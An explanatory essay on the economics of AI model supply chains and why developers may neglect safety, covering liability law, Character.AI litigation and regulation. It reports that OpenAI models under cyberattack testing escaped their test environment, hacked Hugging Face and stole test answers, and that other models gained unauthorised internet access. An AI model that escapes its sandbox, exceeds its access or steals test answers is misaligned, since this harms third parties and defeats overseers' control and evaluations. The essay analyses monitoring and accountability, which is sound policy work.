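A carmaker can discipline its suppliers because it can write down what a part should do, such as the pressure a hose must hold at a certain temperature. Travellers can ask a travel agency's chatbot anything, so no list of requirements covers everything it might get wrong. Even large tests can miss rare failures. If testers see no failures in n independent trials, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. To show with that confidence that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, the agency would need to test 300,000 conversations without a failure. At that rate, an agency with a million conversations a month could still average up to ten such failures a month. Attackers would find more because they look for weak points on purpose.

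Part approval also depends on the part staying the same. Car models last for years, while the most popular AI models are replaced by newer ones within months. An application firm can often ask for a fixed version of a model, which works roughly like a serial number, until the developer retires that version. A firm that repeated 300,000 test conversations for every new version might never finish testing.

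Carmakers also employ engineers who understand the parts they buy, whereas a travel agency has nobody who could examine a language model in the same way, and the developer would be unlikely to let them try. The agency has to rely on tests that the supplier ran and reported, as carmakers did with Takata. Independent testers such as CAISI and Gray Swan can partly fill that gap because they don't rely on the developer's account of the results. A few very large buyers, such as Apple, may be able to do their own checks.

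Size matters for the same reason. Carmakers can usually find another company to make a hose, and a hose maker may depend on two or three carmakers for most of its sales. Most application firms are tiny compared with the model developers they buy from, and cannot demand an audit or make the developer share the cost when something fails. Commoditization would help them a little, because a developer with many equal rivals has to listen to its customers, but they would still need to know what to ask for.

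Research on outsourcing suggests that buyers of AI models may need a different kind of relationship with their suppliers. *Governing supply relationships* (Schmitt and Van Biesebroeck, 2015) links the way carmakers manage an outsourced part to three factors, including complexity. In the research it builds on, the other two are how easily the buyer can put its needs in writing and how capable the supplier is. When the work is complex and hard to specify and the supplier is highly capable, the two firms need to cooperate closely over a long period. A foundation model fits that description well, but routers encourage firms to buy it as an interchangeable commodity.

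Defects are in some ways easier to manage in AI models than in car parts. Every copy of a given model is the same, so nobody has to work out which batch is faulty. A developer that hosts its own model can also correct it for every customer at once, whereas millions of Takata airbags were still unrepaired more than a decade after the large recalls began. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it cannot make firms that have already downloaded the faulty one switch.

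The carmakers' system also mainly protects people who buy cars. Faulty airbags and tyres hurt customers, who complain and sue, or whose families do, while exhaust fumes mostly hurt other people. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. Bosch, a German supplier, had provided the engine-control computers, and German newspapers reported that it had warned Volkswagen in 2007 that using the software this way on the road would be illegal. Volkswagen had the usual power of a carmaker over its suppliers, but it wanted the fault. Bosch kept supplying Volkswagen, and in 2019 paid a fine of €90 million.

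## Why developers still guard their names

People who use a chatbot without knowing which model runs it can't punish the model's developer. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell products under their own names, and they depend on staff, investors and governments who know who they are. If enough money depends on those relationships, a developer has reason to be careful even where users don't know they are using its model.

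### Moving up the stack

Narayanan and Kapur see two ways for a developer to escape thin margins. It can gain something close to a monopoly, or it can sell products built on top of the model. They expect competition at the frontier to continue, which leaves selling products.

Customers already choose products like ChatGPT and Claude Code by name. Developers are also connecting their models to companies' own files and sending engineers to reorganise customers' work around AI. The most ambitious product is the "digital worker", an agent that works alongside a team and learns how the team operates. An early example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026.

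This strategy would give developers a visible name and a healthy margin, both of which a hidden supplier lacks. Makers of business software have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave. AI products can be hard to leave too. An agent accumulates documents, past conversations and custom settings that an equally capable rival model would lack. Contracts can add prepaid credits and multi-year terms, and staff may forget how to do the work unaided. Narayanan and Kapur warn that a digital worker used by every team "effectively cannot be fired" unless the customer can move what it has learned to another supplier.

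The strategy may not work. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT did not succeed, and experienced buyers will insist on being able to switch. Microsoft and Google can also bundle an assistant into office software that companies already pay for, at a price OpenAI and Anthropic will struggle to match.

### Customers who find it hard to leave

Lock-in raises a developer's margin but, like monopoly, makes its customers less likely to leave after a failure. The table uses the earlier example, in which neglecting safety saved $2 per million tokens and the interest rate was 10%, but multiplies the expected loss by the share of customers who would leave. The figures are invented:

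| Developer | Margin | Attribution probability | Customers who would leave | Expected loss from neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden supplier | $1 | 0.05 | All | $0.50 |
| Own brand, easy to leave | $4 | 0.25 | All | $10.00 |
| Own brand, hard to leave | $4 | 0.25 | One in ten | $1.00 |
| Own brand, hard to leave, higher margin | $8 | 0.25 | One in ten | $2.00 |

A developer that sells under its own name has a strong reason to be careful as long as customers can leave. If only a tenth of them would leave, neglect is profitable again, and the margin has to double before the developer breaks even on being careful.

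Customers who have not signed up yet can still go elsewhere. Suppose the developer in the third row expects to double its customers, and a scandal would put off half of the newcomers. That raises the expected loss by $5, to $6. Lock-in is therefore more of a danger once most companies have chosen a supplier than while the market is growing quickly.

Reputation may matter most for work that customers can't easily judge. Narayanan and Kapur liken AI help in writing or professional judgement to the services of lawyers and consultants, whose clients often can't tell good work from bad even afterwards. Such clients rely on trust, so a good name is valuable. But a developer can also more easily keep a good name it doesn't deserve, because using the product reveals little about its quality.

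Users' attachment to a product can even get in the way of safety. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who liked its personality protested until the company brought it back. A developer that withdrew a popular model because it was unsafe might face similar protests.

### Developers that remain suppliers

A developer that sells both models and finished products has some reason to protect the customers of other firms that build on its models. OpenAI's safety training for ChatGPT, for example, also benefits a travel agency that uses the same model. A scandal over the agency's chatbot could also hurt ChatGPT. OpenAI faced this kind of risk when reporters linked its name to a scandal over a teddy bear. But not every safety measure carries over to other firms' products, since the developer can run filters and monitoring on its own product and leave them off elsewhere.

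Developers with no popular product of their own have less to lose because they have no consumer brand to protect. They can still win business by doing well in tests that application firms care about, but they are the most exposed to price competition. Narayanan and Kapur describe Lambert's prediction that the leading developers will let their sales of raw model access decline to protect more profitable products. If he is right, application firms would increasingly buy from developers with little reputation at stake. The leading developers would become more careful about their own products, while the problem of hidden models would get worse.

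### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their ability to carry out cyberattacks escaped from the test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and stole the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and another was a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) says that, to measure the models' full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

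Hugging Face was a bystander to this test, so the harm was external. No application firm stood between OpenAI and the victim, which left reporters only one company to name. But when Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible, or whether the attacker had used a developer's hosted service or an open-weight model. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that Hugging Face's staff analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, but that this did not identify the culprit. OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

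Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, notes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the public knows about the hack only because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it. She says that no policy on frontier models required them to. OpenAI might have been found out anyway, since Hugging Face had gone to the police, and a cover-up would have looked far worse. But the probability of the hack being attributed to OpenAI was evidently well below 1, even with no application firm involved.

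A developer can also shift some of the blame to its own model. Deutsche Welle, for example, ran the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, objected to this kind of language because it suggests the model is at fault rather than the company that ran the experiment.

### Customers stayed, but safety spending rose

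OpenAI's business customers do not seem to have left. The best figures come from Ramp, which manages business spending for more than 70,000 American firms. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that nearly 40% of these firms paid OpenAI in July and nearly 44% paid Anthropic. In August, Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, said that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic that quarter and credited GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had broken into Hugging Face.

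These figures are limited because Ramp's customer base skews towards technology firms and excludes many large companies, and because the August figures cover only a few weeks after the disclosure. Worried customers also had no obvious alternative. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched its own records after the break-in and found three unrelated cases of its models doing something similar.

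The evidence from revenue is similar. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. Growth later stalled, with annualised revenue barely changing in the two months to the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). But the stall began more than two months after OpenAI's disclosure, so other causes, such as competition, seem more likely.

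OpenAI nevertheless spent more on safety. By August it had used 3 million chip-hours investigating the incident. Forlini's sources valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken the chips from other research instead of paying for more. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the new controls add about 20% to the computing power needed during development, and that OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers.

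The delays probably cost more than the investigation. If a new model would add 5% to revenue of $10 billion a quarter, releasing it two weeks late would cost the developer about $77 million in revenue, eleven times Forlini's best guess of $7 million for the investigation.

The incident may have given developers a stronger commercial incentive to invest in safety. The spending and Anthropic's search of its own records both support this. But in explaining why it slowed down, OpenAI cited both the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. That evidence could have led to much of the same spending without any scandal. If the incentive did rise, the pressure seems to have come from governments and investors rather than customers.

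### Governments and the press

Governments reacted quickly. In early August, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general demanded answers from OpenAI, and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. California sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of putting growth before safety and obstructing its investigations. No court has ruled on these claims.

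Besides defending itself, OpenAI has tried to win over governments. In August it asked California to strengthen the state's AI safety law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, which OpenAI had begun to do. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one expert's view that the request could reassure regulators and investors while creating an obstacle for competitors. Both motives make commercial sense, the second because a developer that already pays for a safeguard loses less business if its rivals have to pay for it too.

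Press coverage put pressure on OpenAI but may also have advertised its models. Some people dismissed the affair as marketing, since only a very capable model could have done what these did. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls that theory ridiculous and doubts that any publicity could outweigh the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI does not seem to have intended the affair as marketing, but customers who mainly want capable models might still have been impressed, and the Ramp figures are consistent with that.

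### Staff, investors and insurers

AI researchers are scarce, and they can leave a company they think is reckless. Soon after the break-in, more than 1,000 employees of leading developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

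The letter shows that many staff care about safety, but not that they would leave a developer that neglected it. The staff asked the government to act and did not threaten to resign. Their bosses also largely agreed with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and OpenAI appeared to endorse it.

Investors have more direct power over a company that is about to sell shares. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect the share price at its planned stock-market listing. If the company were worth $1 trillion, a scandal that lowered its value by 1% would cost its owners $10 billion, far more than the investigation cost. But investors care about safety only as far as it affects profits, so they may object to a safeguard that delays a product even if they welcome one that prevents lawsuits.

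Insurers could put a price on safety directly. Suppose a developer wants cover for a $500 million loss that has a 2% chance of happening each year. A fair premium would be $10 million a year. If better monitoring halved the chance, the developer would save $5 million a year, even if its customers never heard about the monitoring. But an insurer that can't measure the improvement will charge careful and careless developers the same, as the American government did when it insured bank deposits. Insurers also know little about how often rare AI failures happen, and they might refuse to cover the worst ones.

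### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic has done more than most developers to build a reputation for safety. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it once promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. In the new version of the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

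An Astral Codex Ten post makes a similar case, estimating that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10% because its researchers and computing power would move to its rivals. Removing the most safety-conscious developer would also end its influence over the government. The post suggests that developers instead promise to slow down if all the others do.

A company could, however, use this reasoning to excuse almost any retreat. OpenAI's experience also suggests that a company can tolerate short pauses. It stopped some training for two weeks in the summer, then paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It stayed in the race after both pauses. But Anthropic's argument is about stopping for as long as the danger lasts, which could set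 a company back much further.

Anthropic was worried about falling behind at the frontier, where margins are highest, so its reason also has little to do with commoditization. A developer with a valuable lead can have a strong reason to rush, even though it has the money to be careful.

On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned promise. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

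Despite the statement, investors bid up Anthropic's shares when they were listed that month. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the criticism, and some investors may have been glad that Anthropic no longer promised to stop. Still, the episode suggests that a company can weaken a well-known safety commitment without an obvious financial penalty.

Written promises at least give outsiders something to check, though a company can avoid that scrutiny by making none. In its safety framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Platformer asked whether the promise applied to the models that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not answer that day, but in August it announced its pause and said that Astra might have reached the critical level.

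### Looking safe and being safe

A developer that wants a reputation for safety will tend to pay first for measures that outsiders can see. Suppose it has $10 million to spend on one of two measures. Publishing the results of a safety test would prevent $5 million of harm and bring in $15 million of extra business. Monitoring models inside the company would prevent $50 million of harm, but outsiders wouldn't notice it was missing until after a disaster, so it is worth just $4 million to the developer. The developer would choose to publish the test results, even though monitoring would prevent ten times as much harm.

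OpenAI fit this pattern before July. It had safeguards for the models it sold but weaker controls on its own experiments, which customers never saw. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company noticed models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the test continue. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' activity "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". Regulators had similar priorities. Toner writes that the US government by then effectively required safety tests before a model's release, but policymakers largely ignored how developers used models internally.

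The scandal made internal monitoring more valuable to OpenAI, because outsiders had started asking about it. The company says it now tracks everything its most capable research models do and can stop one within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The monitoring appears to be real, since OpenAI's September pause began when its monitors caught a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. By contrast, the 15 states say that in July OpenAI learned its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the attack and told the FBI, though OpenAI says its own security team spotted the unusual activity.

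Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of never disclosing at least 80 incidents. On the day the state sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). This must have taken longer than a day to arrange, but the company could choose when to announce it. The evaluators will help most if they can see the internal experiments and publish unwelcome results. OpenAI's employees can also flag incidents for public disclosure, but disputes with the company over what to publish go to OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group.

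## What liability and regulation add

A court can make a developer pay for harm even if none of its customers leave. This matters most when margins are too thin for reputation to keep a developer careful. In the earlier example, neglecting safety saved $2 per million tokens. If neglect also creates a 5% chance that courts will award victims $100 for every million tokens sold, it costs the developer an average of $5 per million tokens, whatever its margin. The victims can include people who never bought anything, so liability can also cover harm that customers ignore. However, a claim has to get past the application firm to reach a hidden developer.

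### Suing the maker of a component

In many countries, someone injured by a faulty product can sue the maker of the faulty part as well as the maker of the finished product. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles this for the European Union. It covers software and components, and applies to products that first go on the market or into use on or after 9 December 2026. Member states must write its rules into national law and may not make them stricter or weaker.

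Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), claimants have to prove that a product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. If a component is at fault, they can claim the full amount from either its manufacturer or the manufacturer of the finished product. According to the directive's preamble, software counts as a product, including software accessed through the cloud, and firms that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. A foundation model behind a chatbot is therefore probably a component. However, the preamble mentions AI systems, not models, and courts have yet to apply it.

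The directive also makes it easier to prove that a defect in the model caused the injury. Once a claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The three-year deadline for suing starts when the victim knows, or should know, which firm is responsible, so hiding the model does not use up that time. Even so, the right to compensation generally expires after ten years.

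Developers have defences against liability. The maker of a component is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. For example, the developer of a model meant for adults could argue that a toymaker created the defect by putting the model in a teddy bear. A developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may be a common defence for models that nobody fully understands. An application firm that substantially changes a model outside the developer's control becomes a manufacturer and is liable for anything its changes affected.

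The directive's biggest limit is that it covers only certain kinds of loss. The table applies it to failures like those described earlier, assuming they happened in Europe and involved a product the new rules cover.

| Loss | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A talking toy tells a child how to light matches and the child is burned | Yes, if the toy or its model was defective |
| A chatbot's false advice costs a traveller a refund | No, because the loss is purely financial |
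| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because only individuals can claim, and only for data they do not use for work |
| An agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective and restoring the photographs costs money |
| A fraudster's AI-written email costs a stranger their savings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A criminal injures a stranger with a weapon that a model helped to design | Uncertain: the criminal's part does not reduce the developer's liability, but the victim still has to show that the model was defective |

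Other laws may help where the directive does not. The traveller, for instance, could sue the travel agency for breach of contract. But the fraud victim has no contract with anyone in the chain, and the directive does not cover the victim's loss either, although it is one of the clearest cases of external harm.

It also leaves out free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If an application firm builds a product on such software, the firm is liable and the software's maker is not. The rule is less clear when a company gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid hosting service. Publishing software on an open repository does not count as selling it unless the company does so in the course of business, and courts will have to decide how much commercial purpose that requires.

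One liability rule might discourage developers from advertising their models in other firms' products. A company that lets another firm put its name on a product can count as a manufacturer of that product, because the name suggests that the company takes responsibility for it. If courts applied this rule to labels such as "powered by GPT-4o", a developer could reduce its legal risk by keeping such labels off other firms' products.

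### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

An American lawsuit tested whether a large technology company could be liable as a component supplier. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which owns the app, along with its two founders and Google.

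The founders of Character Technologies built a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it to the public. They left in 2021 to start their own company. Google later supplied the company with computing power and, in August 2024, rehired both founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the companies' relationship a "complex history".

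In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to proceed (*Order*, 2025). Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it was substantially involved in integrating a component into the product and this made the product defective. The judge reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used similar technology that Google had published. But Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, and had supplied chips that the app could not have existed without.

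The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia pointed to internal research in which Google's staff had warned about LaMDA's dangers. A developer that studies its model's risks thus creates evidence that victims can use against it. This could discourage such research, unless the law also penalises developers that don't do it.

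At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations, which Google disputed, were true. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that a Google spokesperson denied that the company had made the app or any part of it, and that Garcia's lawyer called the ruling "historic".

Garcia settled with all the defendants, including Google, before trial, as a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Families in Colorado, New York and Texas also settled (AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). The agreements were only "in principle" (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST,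 *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). So no court has decided whether Google supplied a component or whether the model was defective.

The ruling is encouraging for victims, but the case was unusual. A developer that sells access to its model has plainly supplied a component, a point Google disputed in its own case, but it is usually less involved in the application's design than Google allegedly was in Character.AI's. The judge cited an earlier case in which a seat maker was found not to have taken a substantial part in building its seats into a car, even though it had designed them jointly with the carmaker, Saturn. Victims of an ordinary application would therefore probably have to prove that the model itself was defective. The judge also left open whether a chatbot's words are speech that the US Constitution protects. If they are, that protection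 could block some claims.

### When the harm exceeds a firm's assets

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy nine months after the settlement. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) gives legal and operational problems as reasons, and *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) also mentions the company's struggle to bring in revenue. In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform. If a court ordered a company of that size to pay victims $500 million, they would not receive that much.

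Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause, and such a firm has little reason to be careful. Suppose a toymaker has $5 million in assets, and each year there is a 2% chance that its talking toy causes $50 million of injuries. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the toymaker expects to lose only 2% of $5 million, or $100,000. It would reject a $300,000 safeguard that removed the whole risk.

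If the victims can also claim from the developer, which can afford to pay the other $45 million, the developer expects to lose $900,000 a year. It would rather pay for the safeguard or refuse to supply a toymaker that didn't have it. Carmakers played a similar role when the airbag maker Takata went bankrupt, although in that case the supplier ran out of money and the better-known carmakers paid.

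The effect depends on the developer being richer than its customers. That is true of Google and OpenAI, but a developer with commodity margins may have few assets. Over time, thin margins therefore weaken liability by reducing what a developer can pay, even though it owes the same amount.

The directive allows, but doesn't require, European countries to use compensation funds for victims whose claims fail because the responsible firm is insolvent. A fund would help victims, but it would make developers more careful only if they paid into it according to the risk they posed.

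### Who pays in the end

Firms can also pass liability along by contract. In an indemnity, one firm promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. Since 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims over what their models produce. For other kinds of harm, their standard terms typically cap what the developer owes at roughly the fees the customer has paid over the past year. If an agency pays $60,000 a year for a model and a court orders it to pay an injured customer $2 million, such a cap would leave the agency to pay at least $1.94 million itself.

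Under the European directive, a contract cannot limit what the injured person may claim, so the victim could sue the developer for the full $2 million despite the cap. The developer and the agency could then argue under national law about how to share the cost. A special rule lets customers of small software makers agree not to recover the money from them, but the leading developers are far too big to qualify.

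A broader indemnity could help a careful developer sell safety that its customers cannot see. Suppose a careful developer expects its model to cause $10,000 in claims per customer each year, and a careless rival expects $40,000. If both promise to cover all claims, each has to add its expected claims to its price, and customers can then choose the safer model by comparing prices. But an application firm with full cover has less reason to be careful about its own part of the product.

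Tsoy shows that in some conditions it makes no difference which firm the law holds responsible. Suppose accidents cost an agency $6 million a year, and a new law makes the developer pay $2 million of that. The developer raises its fee by $2 million. Both firms end up with the same profit as before and the same reason to invest in safety. (This version of the economic model assumes that the two firms also agree on how much safety work the agency will do.)

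Increasing total liability does affect safety investment. In the earlier example with ten agencies, each chose a total safety level of 6. Doubling the accident costs that training can reduce would raise that level to about 8.5. But if the new costs come from accidents that no training can prevent, they only make AI less profitable, and Tsoy finds that safety investment can fall as a result.

The result that dividing liability changes nothing does not hold when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages it owes. The toymaker would not have paid for most of the injuries, so making the developer liable creates a cost that neither firm faced before.

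Developers may also underinvest in safety because customers can't tell how safe a model is. Suppose a safeguard would cost the developer $1 million and save its customers $3 million in accident losses, but customers can't tell whether a model has it. They won't pay more for it, so the developer doesn't build it. If the law makes the developer pay half of the accident losses, the safeguard saves the developer $1.5 million and is worth building, even if customers still can't tell it is there.

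The developer of a free open-weight model has no fee it could raise to cover liability. If it had to pay for accidents, it could make the model safer, start charging, or stop publishing the weights. The European exemption for non-commercial software spares the developer that choice by leaving the whole cost with application firms. Those firms may respond by choosing safer models, but the developer gets no revenue when they choose its model.

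### A safety minimum that lowers safety

A regulator can set a minimum level of safety instead of waiting for accidents. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a rule can make products less safe when it is imposed on application firms, even though these firms know how people use the product. In the paper's model, the developer adds some safety first and the application firm then adds more. The two firms share the revenue in proportions they agreed on before either began.

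Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, two firms split that revenue equally, and each firm's cost is 0.25 times the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each firm adds 1 unit, because adding any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Total safety is 2. Each firm receives 1, spends 0.25 and makes a profit of 0.75.

Now the regulator requires finished products to have a safety level of at least 1.6, which the product already exceeds. But the developer can stop its safety work, knowing that the application firm will have to reach 1.6 alone. The developer then receives 0.80 and spends nothing. Adding its usual unit of safety would raise its revenue by only 0.20 and cost 0.25. So safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

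| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Application firm adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Application firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.6 for the finished product | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 2.5 for the finished product | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 1.23 | 0 |
| 1.2 for the developer's model and 2.4 for the finished product | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

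With these numbers, a minimum below 1.5 has no effect, and one between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe. A minimum above 2 makes the product safer, but the developer leaves nearly all the work to the application firm, which earns nothing.

Minimum safety standards for both firms can make the product safer and both firms more profitable. Each firm would gain if both did more to make the product safe, but without a rule, neither can count on the other to keep a promise to do so. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

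They prove that some weak safety minimum backfires in every version of this simple game in which both firms get part of the revenue. Almost 50,000 simulated games that added performance as a second goal produced both backfires and improvements. The range of minimums that backfire is narrower when the developer's share is small. If the developer in the example received a fifth of the revenue instead of half, only minimums between 1.8 and 2 would backfire. Commoditization could therefore reduce this danger by weakening developers' bargaining position.

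Tsoy finds that a minimum does not backfire. A minimum below the level that agencies would choose anyway changes nothing, and a higher one raises total safety to the minimum without reducing the developer's work. In the example with ten agencies, a minimum of 8 would leave the developer's work unchanged and make each agency do two more units. Each agency would spend $2 million more, save $1.5 million in accident costs, and share the net loss of $500,000 with the developer.

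The two economic models reach different results mainly because the firms agree on payment at different times. Tsoy's developer sets its fee after doing the safety work, so it can charge for part of what the work saves its customers. The developer in Laufer and colleagues' model fixes its share before doing the work, so it gains nothing by making compliance cheaper for the application firm. With the minimum at 1.6, the developer's usual unit of work would raise the application firm's profit from 0.16 to 0.75. If the developer could charge for half the gain, it would earn about 1.05 instead of 0.80 and would keep doing the work.

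The application firms also behave differently in the two papers. Tsoy's agencies aim for a certain total level of safety and make up whatever the developer leaves out. In Laufer and colleagues' unregulated game, the application firm adds 1 unit of safety regardless of what the developer has done, so total safety falls whenever the developer does less.

Tsoy's timing is closer to how most application firms buy models, since developers usually announce prices when a model is ready. Laufer and colleagues' timing fits a long contract for models that do not exist yet, as in Apple's multiyear deal with Google. But if customers can't see the safety work, the risk of a backfire returns even when prices are flexible.

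In Tsoy's economic model, a legal minimum for the developer alone can lower the combined cost without changing total safety. If the law makes the developer in the ten-agency example raise its investment from 6.25 to 25, each agency does less and total safety stays at 6. The combined cost falls by $6.25 million, but the developer loses the same amount, so it would not raise its investment voluntarily.

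The effect is different for work that application firms can't replace, such as securing the weights or testing for dangerous capabilities before release. A rule requiring the developer to do this work adds directly to total safety, while a rule for application firms achieves very little.

### Duties on developers in Europe and California

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties directly on developers of general-purpose AI models, including foundation models. A developer must keep technical documentation and give application firms enough information to understand what its model can and cannot do. This should help those firms judge a model before they agree on a price. The Act does not require those firms to tell end users which model a product runs on.

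The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models that could pose large-scale risks, and it presumes that a model could do so if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including by attacking it. These duties cover open-weight models too, although less powerful ones are exempt from most of the paperwork if they are free. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

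The Act and the liability directive can reinforce each other. A claimant who shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury does not have to prove separately that the product was defective.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state government summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who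 report dangers.

As passed in 2025, SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. That fits Toner's observation that no policy required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. The penalties are also small. They are capped at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

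California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both protect outsiders, which reputation and customer demand largely fail to do. But California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on models, so a fraud victim gets nothing from the penalties under either law.

### Which remedy repairs which link

Each remedy addresses a different reason why a developer might neglect safety.

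| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the base model in the product | Users don't know which model failed | Does nothing for people who never see the product |
| Incident reporting | Failures stay secret | Misses whatever the law does not define as an incident |
| Duties on developers | Customers won't pay to protect outsiders, and application firms can't do the work | Depends on a regulator that can check compliance |
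| Liability for component makers | Blame and costs stop at the application firm | Often excludes purely financial losses; victims still need evidence |
| Compulsory insurance | The responsible firm can't pay | Insurers know little about rare AI failures |

Naming the model and reporting incidents both raise the attribution probability, so they work better together. In the earlier traveller example, naming the model cut the margin needed to keep the developer careful from $4.00 to 80 cents per million tokens. Reporting that revealed every failure would halve either figure.

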